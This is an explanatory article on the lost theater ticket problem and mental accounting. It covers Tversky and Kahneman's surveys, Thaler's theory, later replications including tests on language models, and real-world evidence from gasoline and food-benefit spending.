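# The Lost Theater Ticket Problem and Mental Accounting

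## The two questions and the mental accounts proposed to explain them

The lost theater ticket problem is a pair of survey questions about whether someone who arrives at a theater and discovers a loss would pay $10 for a seat. The person has lost a $10 bill in one question and a ticket that cost $10 in the other. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, found that most people would pay after losing the bill but fewer than half would pay after losing the ticket. They attributed the difference to what psychologists and economists now call mental accounting, in which people sort gains and costs into separate accounts and judge each account by itself. The economist Richard Thaler was working on the same idea in those years and later built a theory of household spending around it.

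### The survey

In the lost-cash version, respondents imagine that they plan to see a play with $10 admission and notice on the way in that they have lost a $10 bill. Of 183 respondents, 88% said they would still buy a ticket. In the lost-ticket version, they have already paid $10 for the ticket and notice on the way in that they have lost it. The seat had no number and the ticket can't be recovered, so they can't ask the box office for a replacement. Of 200 respondents, 46% said they would buy another ticket and 54% said they would not.

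The respondents were students at Stanford University and the University of British Columbia, who filled in brief questionnaires in class. Different students answered the two versions (a between-subjects design), so nobody saw the comparison that makes the answers look odd. The choices were hypothetical. Tversky and Kahneman repeated one of the gambling problems in the same article with real payoffs, and the pattern held, but that isn't evidence about theater tickets. Luck in sampling cannot account for the gap of 42 percentage points, because the 95% interval for groups of this size runs from about 34 to 50 points. Later surveys examined whether people outside these two North American universities answer the same way.

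The gap is interesting because the two people at the door are equally well off. Let W be a person's wealth before buying or losing anything. The choices then lead to these final positions:

| | Buy a ticket now | Go home |
|---|---|---|
| Lost-cash version | W − $20, and the play | W − $10, no play |
| Lost-ticket version | W − $20, and the play | W − $10, no play |

The rows are identical. In both versions the first $10 is a sunk cost, money that no choice can recover, and the remaining choice is between seeing the play and keeping another $10. Standard economics treats money as fungible, meaning that any dollar can replace any other, whatever its source or label. On that view, someone who would pay after losing the bill should also pay after losing the ticket, though philosophers and economists disagree about whether a rational person has to.

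### Reference points and three kinds of account

The proposed explanation starts from prospect theory, a model of choice that Kahneman and Tversky published in 1979. In that model, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from a reference point, a state they treat as neutral, rather than by the total wealth it leaves them with. A value function converts each gain or loss into a subjective value. The function is steeper for losses than for gains, so losing $10 hurts more than finding $10 pleases. It also flattens as gains or losses grow, so the step from $10 to $20 feels bigger than the step from $110 to $120.

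Nothing in the theory so far distinguishes a lost bill from a lost ticket. It also needs a rule for which gains and costs people combine before judging them. Tversky and Kahneman supplied one with the psychological account, which they later called a mental account. An account specifies which outcomes a person evaluates together and which reference outcome counts as normal. For example, a car buyer judges the purchase as a whole, by how the car runs and what similar cars sell for, rather than experiencing the price as a loss and then the car as a gift.

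How much a mental account includes can change a decision, as another problem in the 1981 article shows. Respondents imagined that they were about to buy a jacket for $125 and a calculator for $15, and that the salesman told them the calculator was on sale for $10 at another branch, a 20-minute drive away. When asked whether they would make the trip, 68% said yes. A different group read the same story with the prices exchanged, so that the jacket cost $15 and the calculator cost $125, or $120 at the other branch. The trip still saved $5, but only 29% said they would make it.

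In an award address published in 1984, Kahneman and Tversky, in *Choices, Values, and Frames*, used this problem to distinguish three kinds of account:

- A minimal account holds only the differences between the options. Driving brings a gain of $5 and costs some inconvenience, and everything else drops out, including the price of the calculator. The two versions look the same.
- A topical account covers one subject, here the purchase of the calculator, and takes its reference level from the context. The saving appears as a fall from $15 to $10 in one version and from $125 to $120 in the other. The price of the jacket stays out.
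- A comprehensive account takes in wider finances, such as the jacket and the rest of the month's expenses. The versions look the same again, since the two items together cost $140 without the drive and $135 with it.

Only the topical account predicts different answers. Because the value function flattens, $5 off a small price counts for more than $5 off a large one. For illustration, if the felt size of a price grew with its square root, the drop from $15 to $10 would weigh about three times as much as the drop from $125 to $120. The survey is good evidence that people compared the saving with the price of the calculator, but weaker evidence about the exact shape of the curve, since a shopper who thinks in percentages (a third off against 4% off) would answer the same way. Thaler discussed the calculator problem again in a 1999 review, and Li and Feldman later set out to replicate the problems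 covered there in *Revisiting mental accounting classic paradigms*.

Tversky and Kahneman also saw signs of the same habit in shop prices. In 1979, the economists Pratt, Wise and Zeckhauser reported that the spread in what different stores charge for the same product grows almost in proportion to its average price. For a product twice as expensive, the standard deviation was 1.86 times as large. If shoppers worked equally hard to save a dollar on anything, the spread should be about the same for cheap and expensive products. This evidence is suggestive at best, because stores have their own reasons for pricing as they do, but it is consistent with shoppers making about the same effort to save $15 on a $150 item as to save $5 on a $50 item.

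The two articles differ on which account people normally use. In 1981, Tversky and Kahneman thought that people usually favor the minimal account because it saves effort, because it respects the intuition that consequences should follow from acts, and because pleasure and pain respond more to changes than to steady states. They treated the calculator and the theater ticket as situations in which people use a "more inclusive account" instead. By 1984 they had made the topical account the rule, the frame people adopt spontaneously. This change doesn't affect their explanation of the ticket answers, which in both articles rests on an account for the play that includes more than the choice at the door.

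### How the play comes to cost $20

People normally see a trip to the theater as an exchange of the ticket price for the experience of the play. Buying a $10 ticket opens a mental account for that exchange, with $10 as the cost and the play as the benefit still to come. Losing the ticket does not remove the $10 from the account. A second ticket belongs to the same topic, so the buyer posts, or assigns, its price to the same account. This raises the total cost of seeing the play to $20, which many people who were happy to pay $10 are unwilling to pay.

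In the lost-bill question, the person has not yet bought a ticket, and the missing $10 has no special connection with the play. The loss therefore goes to a different mental account, and the play still costs $10. According to Kahneman and Tversky, the lost cash affects the decision only by making the person feel slightly less affluent.

The account to which the loss is posted can by itself change the decision. Suppose a theatergoer values an evening at this play at $15. After losing the bill, she weighs $15 of enjoyment against a cost of $10 and buys a ticket. After losing the ticket, she weighs the same $15 against $20 and doesn't buy another. If she ignored the sunk cost, she would buy in both cases, because another $10 would get her a $15 evening. A theatergoer who values the play at $30 buys in both cases even with the topical account. The explanation is therefore consistent with the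 46% who said they would replace the ticket. It requires only that a good number of people value the play at between one and two ticket prices.

Tversky and Kahneman inferred the mental accounts from students' yes-or-no answers. The published results include no question about how much the play now seemed to cost, and they wrote only that many respondents "apparently" found $20 excessive. The theory also has an internal difficulty, because someone who goes home has still spent $10 without seeing the play, and the second $10 should hurt less than the first on a value curve that flattens as losses grow. Researchers have since asked whether mental accounting would make people less willing to replace a lost ticket.

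### Thaler's theory of mental accounting

Thaler and the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky developed the idea of mental accounts by drawing on each other's work. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Background on the Sveriges Riksbank Prize in Economic Sciences* (2017), published for Thaler's prize, he was the first economist to apply prospect theory to economic problems. He did so in 1980, one year after the theory appeared, and extended it from gambles to choices without risk. The 1981 article cites Thaler's 1980 paper, *Toward a positive theory of consumer choice*, for a "closely related treatment" of accounts, and its calculator problem builds on examples by Thaler and the statistician Leonard Savage. In 1984 Kahneman and Tversky acknowledged "a large debt" to Thaler's work, including an article in press that came out in 1985 and set out mental accounting as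 a theory in its own right.

By the 1999 review, the theory covered how people perceive outcomes, how often they balance their accounts, and how they assign spending to categories.

The work on perception began with the observation that the value function is steeper for losses than for gains. In 1980 Thaler pointed out that credit card companies wanted shops to call the difference between cash and credit prices a "cash discount", never a "credit card surcharge". The difference is the same, but customers feel a surcharge as a loss and a missed discount only as a forgone gain. Thaler's 1985 article added rules for combining outcomes. Because the value function flattens as gains and losses grow, two separate gains of $10 please more than one gain of $20, and two separate losses of $10 hurt more than one loss of $20. People who want to feel as well off as possible should therefore keep their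 gains separate and combine their losses. Thaler later interpreted the evidence as showing that people broadly behave this way, although many find it hard to combine losses.

The same article split the satisfaction from a purchase into two parts. Acquisition utility is what the good would be worth to the buyer as a gift, minus the price. Transaction utility depends on how the price compares with a reference price, which is what the buyer expects to pay or thinks fair. Because a deal feels bad, a buyer may refuse something even when it is worth more to him than it costs. Paying $20 in total to see a $10 play looks like such a deal.

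People's choices also depend on when they open and close their accounts. An investor who buys a share opens an account with the purchase price as its reference point. Selling below that price closes the account at a loss, which is painful, so investors tend to hold on to losing shares and sell winning ones. At the race track, the natural accounting period is a day. Tversky and Kahneman described a bettor who has lost $140 by the last race and is considering a $10 bet on a long shot. If he starts afresh with each race, he sees a $10 risk for a gain of $140, but if he balances his account at the end of the day, he sees a chance to break even and finds the bet more tempting. Long shots are indeed most popular in the last race. In Thaler's 1980 example, a family drives through a snowstorm to a basketball game because staying at home would close the account for their expensive tickets at a loss.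 They would have stayed at home if the tickets had been free.

The theory conflicts most plainly with fungibility when people sort their spending into categories such as housing, food and clothes. Each category has its own mental budget, which limits what they will spend on it, and its own reference point. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences illustrates this with the actor Gene Hackman's story about his friend Dustin Hoffman. When they were poor, Hoffman asked him for a loan, although jars of money labeled "rent" and "utilities", among other things, stood on the kitchen counter. The jar for food was empty. Chicago Booth's *Are You Shopping Irrationally* retells a story Thaler used about two couples whose fish an airline lost on their way home. The airline paid them $300, and they spent $225 on the fanciest restaurant dinner of their lives. "Money is not supposed to have labels attached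 to it," Thaler wrote, but this money had the labels "windfall gain" and "food".

If people treated money as fungible, Hoffman would have moved a few dollars between jars, and the couples would have treated the $300 as a small addition to everything they owned. Standard consumer theory assumes that they would, because in that theory a dollar has the same use wherever it is kept. In Thaler's theory, the value of a sum depends on the account that holds it. Such accounts can still be useful. Many households keep savings at a low interest rate while owing credit card debt at a much higher one. They would pay less interest if they used the savings to pay off the card, but a person with weak self-control might soon run the debt up again and then have no savings either. Setting the savings aside under a separate label costs that person some interest but keeps them from spending the money.

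## Surveys that repeated the questions

When researchers asked new respondents the two questions in the 2020s, people were again less willing to buy a ticket after losing one than after losing cash. The gap ranged from 13 to 33 percentage points, smaller than in 1981. Much of the discussion since has been about whether a $10 ticket still means what it did in 1981.

### The 1981 price, forty years later

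Li and Feldman came closest to repeating the original survey, and they kept the ticket price at $10. Their 2025 article covers 17 of the problems in Thaler's 1999 review. They recruited 1,007 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. To keep the survey short, they gave each person a random half of the 18 question blocks, so about 250 people answered each version of the ticket problem.

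The article is a registered report, meaning reviewers assessed the method and the planned analysis before the survey began. This leaves researchers little room to pick the analysis with the most striking result after seeing the data. Chambers (2025) confirmed in *Mental accounting under the microscope*, the recommendation that concluded the review, that none of the data existed when the plan was accepted.

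Of the 252 people who imagined losing a $10 bill, 228 (90%) said they would buy a ticket. Of the 251 who imagined losing the ticket, 194 (77%) said they would buy another. The gap of 13 points (95% interval about 7 to 20) is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is less than a third of the 42-point gap in the original survey. Li and Feldman compared the two results using Cramér's V, which runs from 0, when the version makes no difference to the answers, to 1, when it determines them completely. It was 0.17 for their own survey and 0.44 for the original.

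Almost all of the change came from people asked to imagine losing the ticket. The share of them who would buy another rose from 46% in the original survey to 77% in the new one. Among people asked to imagine losing cash, the share who would buy a ticket went from 88% to 90%.

The calculator problem replicated less well. Only 11% would drive 20 minutes to save $5 on a $15 calculator, and 7% would do it to save $5 on a $125 calculator. The original figures were 68% and 29%. The new difference is small enough to be chance, and Li and Feldman counted the problem as a failed replication. One of their participants pointed out that the drive might now cost more than $5. Barnabas Szaszi, whose review appears alongside Chambers's recommendation, found this so plausible that he would not have called the result a failure. If nearly everyone thinks the trip is a waste of money, answers to the two versions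 can hardly differ, whatever people compare the $5 with.

Li and Feldman had kept the old prices because new ones could have explained any difference from the original results. An earlier project, Many Labs 2, had updated them. According to *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model* (2023), which summarizes the results, 49% of participants would make the trip for the cheap item and 32% for the expensive one. The project had 7,228 participants, so the 17-point gap is well established. Higher prices seem to have restored the calculator effect, although at less than half its original size. Many Labs 2 also changed the items, so the prices may not be the only cause.

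### Does inflation explain the smaller gap?

A cheap ticket should shrink the gap, because in the mental accounting explanation, losing the ticket changes the decision only for people who value the play at between one and two ticket prices. When tickets cost $10 and most people would pay $30 for an evening at the theater, few people fall in that range. Inflation should therefore make people more willing to replace a lost ticket, while their willingness to buy one after losing cash should stay about as high as before. Li and Feldman's survey found this pattern.

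Miccoli and Reips (2025), in *Exact Versus Conceptual Replication*, ran three online experiments to test the effect of price. They noted that a dollar in 1984 was worth about $2.62 in July 2021, which would make a $10 ticket about $26. Their first experiment kept the $10 price and the between-subjects design, in which each person answers only one version. The other two raised the ticket price and the loss to €40. In Experiment 2, each person answered both versions, in an order that varied from person to person. Experiment 3 returned to one version per person.

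The table compares their results with the earlier ones. Its last column gives the odds ratio, calculated from the published counts or percentages. In Li and Feldman's survey, for example, the odds of buying were 228 to 24 after losing cash and 194 to 57 after losing the ticket. Dividing the first odds by the second gives an odds ratio of 2.8.

| Survey | People | Price | Would buy after losing cash | Would buy after losing the ticket | Gap in points | Odds ratio |
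|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tversky and Kahneman | 383 | $10 | 88% | 46% | 42 | 8.6 |
| Li and Feldman | 503 | $10 | 90% | 77% | 13 | 2.8 |
| Miccoli and Reips, Experiment 1 | 410 | $10 | 80% | 65% | 15 | 2.1 |
| Experiment 2 (both versions) | 270 | €40 | 69% | 36% | 33 | 3.9 |
| Experiment 3 | 365 | €40 | 58% | 33% | 25 | 2.7 |

Miccoli and Reips concluded that inflation weakens the effect. At €40 most people refused to replace the ticket, as in 1981, and the gap was wider than at $10. Research on a different problem gives some support for updating old questions. *Choosing rejecting and closely replicating 30 years later* concerns a 1993 finding about how people choose and reject options. A later team had partly failed to replicate it with the original descriptions, some of whose features no longer seemed good or bad in the way they once had. The 1993 findings replicated in full with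 new descriptions that had updated features.

The percentages make the experiments look like a stronger test of inflation than they are, because no experiment randomly assigned people to a $10 or a €40 ticket. Miccoli and Reips recruited the groups at different times and partly from different places. Reddit supplied 35% of the people in Experiment 1 and 22% of those in Experiment 3, while the University of Konstanz's participant pool supplied 10% and 40%. Experiment 2 also changed the design by showing people both versions, and they may exaggerate the contrast because they guess what the researchers are looking for. Miccoli and Reips ran Experiment 3 partly to address this problem. The lost cash also differed, since there is no €40 note and people had to imagine losing several notes.

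Experiments 1 and 3 share a design, so they offer the cleanest comparison. The gap grew by about 10 points, but the 95% interval for that increase runs from roughly −3 to 23 points, so the data are consistent with either a large effect of price or none.

In Experiment 3, Miccoli and Reips also varied whether people bought the ticket at the box office or online. In the online scenario, 75% would buy a ticket after losing cash and 29% after losing the ticket, a gap of 46 points. In the box-office scenario, as in the original problem, the figures were 43% and 37%. If the higher price had restored the conditions of 1981, the box-office scenario should have shown a large gap too. Miccoli and Reips suggested that differences in age and in liking for the theater might explain the result, but advised caution because the other two experiments did not show the same pattern.

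The €40 price was also well above the old $10 adjusted for inflation, which is $26. In a pretest with 49 people, most put their maximum price for a theater ticket between €31 and €40. Many respondents may have found the play too expensive before they lost anything, which would explain why only 58% in Experiment 3 would buy a ticket after losing cash. People who refuse in both versions also reduce the gap between them, so a price of €25 or €30 might have produced a larger gap.

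The odds ratios are another reason to doubt that inflation fully explains the weaker effect in later surveys. When nearly everyone buys, the gap in percentage points can't grow much, but this limit affects the odds ratio less. The odds ratio was about the same for Li and Feldman's $10 ticket (2.8) and the €40 ticket in Experiment 3 (2.7), but it was 8.6 in the original survey, with a 95% interval from about 5 to 15. Inflation probably explains some of the increase in people willing to replace a $10 ticket, but raising the price has not produced an effect as large as the original. Students in 1981 may have reacted unusually strongly, or theatergoing may have changed in ways that a new price doesn't account for. A survey that randomly assigned people to several ticket prices would show how much of the difference is due to price.

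### Differences between countries and people

In the largest international test, *The Robustness of Mental Accounting Across 21 Countries*, Priolo, Stablum and colleagues (2026) gave 5,589 people a set of mental accounting scenarios. Every scenario replicated when they combined the countries in a statistical model that let the size of each effect vary by country. When they analyzed each country separately, 133 of 147 effects (90.5%) replicated. These totals cover all the scenarios together, so they support mental accounting in general but do not give the size of the lost-ticket gap. An effect can replicate and still be much smaller than the original, as happened in Li and Feldman's survey.

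Priolo and colleagues also found signs that effects known from richer countries may be weaker in poorer ones. Differences also appear among fairly rich countries. Hoffmann and Anwar (2024), in *The Influence of Culture on the Lure of Choice*, surveyed 837 people in Australia, China, Germany and the United States. They translated the questions, converted the sums into local currencies and matched the national samples by age and gender. People in China and Germany showed less mental accounting than people in the United States.

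The reason for that difference is unclear. Hoffmann and Anwar measured cultural values, including how readily people accept unequal power and how much uncertainty bothers them. They linked these values to other tendencies, but linked mental accounting to age and type of job instead. Their measure of mental accounting also combined answers to several problems, so a country's score may not predict its answers about theater tickets. Half the participants in Miccoli and Reips's Experiment 3 were from Germany, and the sample as a whole showed a wider gap in percentage points than Li and Feldman's Americans did. The ticket prices differed, so this doesn't reverse the national ranking, but it is a reason to be cautious about applying the ranking to the ticket problem.

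People within one country also differ in how strongly they keep mental accounts. Muehlbacher and Kirchler (2019), in *Individual Differences in Mental Accounting*, developed a questionnaire to measure this. People with higher scores tended to be more conscientious and financially literate, while those with more education or a tendency to act without planning tended to score lower. The link with financial literacy fits better with Thaler's view that separate accounts can help people control their spending than with the idea that people keep them simply because they know too little about money.

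In one study, Muehlbacher and Kirchler gave the ticket problem to 165 people, recruited by email in 2016, to see whether a person's questionnaire score affected how much the lost ticket mattered. They also asked whether people had come across the problem before, and 36.5% had, through the media, books or their studies. People who know the puzzle may give the answer they think is rational, which could be a serious problem for any new survey. Those who knew it did not differ from the others in their choices or in how the version they read affected them, but they numbered only about 60, too few to rule out a modest effect. Familiarity may explain the smaller gap in recent surveys, but so far there is no evidence that it does.

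### Language models as respondents

Familiarity is a bigger problem when the respondents are language models, because their training text may include both the ticket problem and its usual explanation. Malberg and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, turned the problem into an investment decision. In one variant, an investment is lost for good, and the model chooses whether to make another like it. In the other, there is a separate loss of the same amount, and the model chooses whether to go ahead with the original investment. The model answers on a seven-point scale, and they treated a difference between the variants as a sign of mental accounting. The change of subject makes such a difference harder to interpret, because losing one investment can be evidence that the next is risky, while losing a ticket is not evidence about the play. An older test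 of the calculator problem, in *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model*, found no human-like pattern, as a GPT model answered 1,040 times and chose to make the trip every time, in both versions. Repeated answers from one model are no substitute for a sample of people. Where a model does answer as people do, it may be imitating them, and *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) describes a way to test this with bets on a coin toss. Before the models choose, they read that people in an earlier experiment had mostly accepted or mostly turned down a series of bets. If the models' choices follow whichever majority they read about, imitation is a better explanation than any attitude to losses.

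### Imagined losses and real purchases

All the human respondents in these surveys imagined both the loss and the purchase. Some of the 77% who said they would replace the ticket may not have done so at a box office, where they would have had to spend a real $10 or €40. If people overstate their willingness to buy equally in both versions, the measured gap is about right. If they overstate it more after losing a ticket, perhaps because they want to seem sensible about sunk costs, the surveys understate the gap. The answers alone don't show which is happening.

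The surveys establish a minimum for the share of people whose answers depend on what they imagine losing. When 90% would buy a ticket after losing cash and 77% would after losing the ticket, at least 13% of that population would answer differently in the two situations. The true share may be higher, because anyone who would buy only after losing the ticket cancels out someone who would buy only after losing cash. In Miccoli and Reips's Experiment 2, the same people answered both versions, and at least a third changed their answer.

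It is harder to tell why respondents answered as they did, because different reasons can lead to the same "no". Someone who won't replace the ticket may feel that the play now costs $20, as Tversky and Kahneman proposed, or may instead be annoyed at having been careless or no longer in the mood for a play.

In Experiments 2 and 3, Miccoli and Reips asked people the most they would pay for a theater ticket in real life. The answers could help to separate these explanations. People who named higher prices were more likely to buy whatever they had lost, but that would be true with or without mental accounts. If mental accounting explains the gap, then with a €40 ticket it should be widest among people who would pay between €40 and €80, whereas annoyance could put people off regardless of their maximum price. Miccoli and Reips used the maximum price only to predict how likely people were to buy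 overall, so their analysis does not test for this pattern.

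## Experiments and spending records that test the explanation

Adding the price of the lost ticket to the cost of the play does not by itself give anyone a reason to go home. A theatergoer who values the play at $15 and has lost her $10 ticket still does $5 better by buying another. If she buys it, her account for the evening ends at −$5, because she has spent $20 to see a play worth $15 to her. If she goes home, it ends at −$10, because she has spent $10 and seen nothing.

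The same holds for any prices. Let V be the value of the play, s the money already spent on it and p the price of a new ticket. Buying leaves the account at V − s − p, and going home leaves it at −s. The sunk cost s appears in both, so she does better to buy whenever V is greater than p. A curved value function doesn't change this, since a loss of $5 still feels better than a loss of $10.

If she judges the enjoyment and the costs separately, the curve implies that she should be more willing to buy a ticket after losing one than after losing cash. Suppose again that the felt size of a cost grows with its square root. The felt size is then 3.2 for a $10 cost and 4.5 for a $20 cost, so a second ticket adds only 1.3. After she loses a bill, the ticket is the first cost in the account and adds the full 3.2. Every survey has found the opposite, that people are more willing to buy after losing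 cash.

She refuses only if she compares the $20 with the $15 and doesn't consider how the account would look if she went home. A simple spending rule would have that effect, such as a $15 cap on what she pays in total to see the play, or a mental budget of, say, $15 a week for entertainment. Either rule would lead her to refuse, but a sports ticket she bought on Tuesday would count as much as the lost ticket under the budget and not at all under the cap.

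### When past payments make people persist

The better-known effect of sunk costs is that people carry on with something because they have paid for it. Thaler's example is a man who develops tennis elbow soon after paying a club's membership fee and keeps playing in agony to avoid wasting the money. Kahneman and Tversky called this the dead-loss effect. The man can regard the fee as the cost of his tennis as long as he plays, but if he stops he has to recognize it as a dead loss, which may be worse than the pain.

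Their explanation depends on losses hurting more than costs of the same size, and they had some evidence for this. They asked 132 undergraduates whether they would accept a gamble with a 10% chance to win $95 and a 90% chance to lose $5, and whether they would pay $5 for a lottery ticket with a 10% chance to win $100. The two offers have the same possible outcomes and odds, yet 55 students answered them differently. Of these, 42 rejected the gamble but accepted the lottery ticket, and 13 did the reverse. They also cited a similar result on insurance from Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein. Given a choice between a sure loss of $50 and a 25% chance of losing $200, 80% of people took the gamble, but only 35% refused to pay $50 to insure against the same risk.

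The dead-loss effect should encourage people who lose a ticket to replace it. If they go home, the first $10 is a dead loss, but if they buy a second ticket, they can think of the whole $20 as the price of an evening out. This may be why some people say they would buy again, but it can't explain why others refuse.

Li and Feldman tested Thaler's example of the basketball game in a snowstorm, for which he had offered a prediction but no data. They asked each of 502 people whether they would go with tickets they had bought for $40, and whether they would go with free tickets from friends. With the tickets they had bought, 32% said they would go, compared with 14% with the free ones. The published test statistics imply that 95 people would go only if they had paid for the tickets, and three would go only if the tickets were free. Payment clearly made some people more willing to go, though 68%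 would stay home even with the $40 tickets.

The same people also read about the tennis player, with a yearly fee of $300, and 76% said they would stop playing. Li and Feldman counted this against Thaler's prediction and suggested that the expectation of physical pain may override sunk costs. But nobody answered a version with a free membership, so we can't tell whether any of the other 24% would keep playing because of the fee.

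A past payment makes some people go out in a snowstorm and others go home from the theater. Chip Heath (1995), in *Escalation and De-Escalation of Commitment in Response to Sunk Costs*, explained both with mental budgets. He proposed that people set a budget for a project, add up what they spend on it and quit when the total would exceed the budget, even if the next dollar would be well spent. They persist too long mainly when they have set no budget or when the costs are hard to track.

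Heath's proposal fits the two situations well. A second theater ticket costs another $10, which is easy to add to the first. The drive through the snow takes effort and carries some danger, but neither counts against a budget in dollars. The family can therefore avoid wasting its $40 without going over any limit.

No result could count against the explanation if researchers inferred a budget whenever people stopped spending and no budget whenever they continued. A test has to establish the budget's limit beforehand, or vary something that should use up the budget and see whether people buy less. Most experiments have done the second by changing what people spent money on earlier in the week.

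### Does it matter what the earlier money bought?

People who keep separate budgets must first decide which expenses belong together. Henderson and Peterson (1992), in *Mental accounting and categorization*, treated mental accounting as an example of how people ordinarily sort things into categories. They also suggested that the categories are nested, with larger budgets for broader ones. They did not predict how people with nested budgets would spend, so their work describes the form of the accounts more than what happens when one runs out.

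Heath and Soll (1996), in *Mental Budgeting and Consumer Decisions*, ran three studies of how mental budgeting affects spending. In the second, 66 MBA students considered purchases such as a $25 theater ticket, imagining that earlier in the week they had paid for something related, such as a sports ticket, received it as a gift, or paid for something unrelated, such as a flu inoculation. The earlier item was worth $50 for half the students and $20 for the rest.

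The free sports ticket and the $50 inoculation help rule out two other explanations. People who paid $50 for a sports ticket might turn down the theater ticket because they have had enough entertainment for one week, but then they would also turn it down if the sports ticket had been free. If the reason were that they had $50 less to spend, they would also turn it down after paying for an inoculation. Someone who would buy the theater ticket in both of these situations, but not after paying for a sports ticket, seems to be following a budget for entertainment.

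Heath and Soll found more of this restraint after $50 purchases than after $20 ones, and more after purchases that people considered typical of the category. The correlation between a purchase's typicality and the share of students who held back was 0.80 in the $50 group and 0.67 in the $20 group. These correlations are strong, but they describe 27 purchases rather than individual students, and each group had only about 33 students. Li and Feldman were puzzled that Heath and Soll compared the two groups with a paired test, since the groups contained different students. The reported degrees of freedom fit a test that pairs the two groups' results for each of the 27 purchases, which would explain the choice.

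Thaler's 1999 review illustrated this research with a different pair of expenses, a sports game and a parking ticket. Li and Feldman found no statistics for that pair in Heath and Soll's article, so they repeated the theater part of the second study. Each participant answered five questions about buying a $25 theater ticket later in the week. The table shows the share who would buy it among the 252 people in the $20 group and the 254 in the $50 group.

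| Earlier in the week | $20 group | $50 group |
|---|---|---|
| Received a free dinner | 85% | 83% |
| Received a free sports ticket | 80% | 78% |
| Paid for dinner | 55% | 40% |
| Paid for a sports ticket | 41% | 28% |
| Paid for an inoculation | 43% | 30% |

As Heath and Soll would expect, people were 12 points less willing to see the play after spending $50 on a sports ticket than after spending it on dinner. Spending doesn't explain the whole gap, because a free sports ticket also reduced willingness by 5 points more than a free dinner did. That leaves about 7 points attributable to the budget, and about 9 in the $20 group.

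The inoculation result doesn't fit the explanation. A medical expense should leave an entertainment budget untouched, so most people should still have been willing to buy the theater ticket. Only 30% were, about the same as after the sports ticket. People answered both questions in the same survey, which usually makes them exaggerate a difference, yet their answers hardly differed. The size of the expense also mattered about equally whatever it was for. Raising it from $20 to $50 reduced the share willing to buy by 15 percentage points after dinner, 13 after the sports ticket and 14 after the inoculation.

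Li and Feldman called the evidence mixed and recommended a fuller replication with all of Heath and Soll's purchases. That seems fair, since one medical expense can't settle the matter. An inoculation may put people off an evening out for reasons other than money, and no participants were asked about a free one. But these answers are poor support for the idea that people keep a separate budget for each category. It seems more likely that many people keep one account for whatever they can spare that week and count almost all their spending against it. That would still conflict with the standard view of money, because $50 is a tiny part of what most people earn in a year, and spending it should not more than halve the number who want to see a play.

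A single weekly account can't explain the lost theater ticket problem either. Losing a $10 bill would reduce the money left for the week by as much as losing a ticket, so people would answer both versions alike. In Li and Feldman's own survey, people answered them differently. The difference must come from something tied more closely to the play, such as a limit on what this one evening may cost or annoyance at paying for it twice. The research on entertainment budgets tests neither of these.

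Categories may also be less distinct than the experiments assume. Fei, Bartels and Zhang (2024), in *Consumers' Mental Representation of Expenditures*, noted that dining out can count as food or as entertainment, depending on the context. They argued that people arrange expenses in a hierarchy, much as they arrange animals, so that cereal is classed first as a breakfast food and then, more broadly, as food. They asked people to sort common expenses into piles and then to group the piles. Different people produced similar arrangements, which were fairly stable over three months. On this view, budgets have no sharp boundaries, and an expense should reduce later spending more when the two items are closer in the hierarchy. That could explain why people are somewhat less willing to buy a theater ticket after paying for a dinner, but paying for an inoculation should then have the smallest effect.

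### Gasoline, food benefits and groceries

Purchase records provide a real-money test of the broader claim that people don't treat money as fungible, but the records can't show what people do after losing a ticket.

In *Fungibility and Consumer Choice* (2013), Justine Hastings and Jesse Shapiro used the fact that the prices of regular, midgrade and premium gasoline tend to rise and fall together, so the extra cost of premium is about the same whether regular is $2 or $4 a gallon. For a household that buys 1,000 gallons a year, a price rise of $1 a gallon is like a $1,000 pay cut. If money is fungible, the price rise should affect the household's choice of grade no more than the pay cut would.

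Household purchase records show that people switched to lower grades of gasoline when gasoline prices rose, and by much more than the loss of income could explain. When prices fell steeply in 2008, people moved to better grades, even though a financial crisis gave many households reason to economize. Thaler, in his book *Misbehaving* (2015), put that shift at about fourteen times what one would expect if households treated money as fungible. The same shoppers did not start buying better milk or orange juice, as they might have if they had felt richer. The natural reading is that they had a certain amount in mind for gasoline and, when prices fell, spent what was left of it on a better grade.

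These results also rule out the kind of thinking seen in the calculator problem. Drivers who judge the extra 20 cents for premium as a percentage of the price should find it less extravagant at $4 a gallon than at $2, and so buy more premium when gasoline is expensive. The records show that drivers bought less. This matches the prediction from category budgets and contradicts the one from relative savings, the other of the two best-known ideas in mental accounting.

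Hastings and Shapiro compared three psychological models, and a simple model of category budgeting fitted the data well. But two other models also captured important features of the data. One was loss aversion, in which drivers dislike paying more than they are used to, and in the other, unusual prices attract extra attention. The data are therefore stronger evidence that people don't treat money as fungible than they are for any one explanation of why.

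Their second study, *How Are SNAP Benefits Spent?* (2018), concerns the US program that gives poor households money they can spend only on food. Most recipients spend more on food than they get in benefits, so the restriction doesn't limit their overall spending. They can use the benefits for groceries they would have bought anyway and spend the cash they save on something else. A household that spends $400 a month on food and receives $300 in benefits should therefore treat the benefits like $300 in cash.

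Hastings and Shapiro tracked households through a grocery chain's records and found that they didn't treat food benefits like cash. Each extra $100 in benefits raised spending on eligible food by $50 to $60, while an extra $100 in cash raised it by no more than about $10. The pattern also held among households whose benefits were smaller than their food bills, so the rule that benefits can only be spent on food can't be the cause.

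Households may join the program because their lives have changed, and someone who loses a job or has a baby may start to buy more groceries regardless of how the money is labeled. Hastings and Shapiro therefore estimated the effect in three ways, using spending around the time households joined, exits that followed the program's fixed schedule for renewing benefits, and benefit increases that Congress had passed into law. Renewal dates and acts of Congress don't depend on events in a particular family, and the three methods gave similar answers. This is probably the best evidence that labels change spending. It leaves open whether people keep a food budget in their heads or whether, for instance, the household member who holds the benefit card has different priorities from the one who holds the cash.

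Deliberate budgets are common, but people often exceed them. *How Consumers Budget* (Zhang, Sussman and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey in which about 66% of respondents said they currently budget, including many who were not short of money. According to *The influence of budgets on consumer spending* (2023), budgets can be wildly optimistic and still strongly influence what people spend. Impulsive consumers break their budgets more often, mainly because they set them lower rather than because they spend more. A limit that people regularly exceed does not explain well why a theatergoer would turn back at the door over $5. A budget may work better as a reference point that makes further spending less pleasant without ruling it out.

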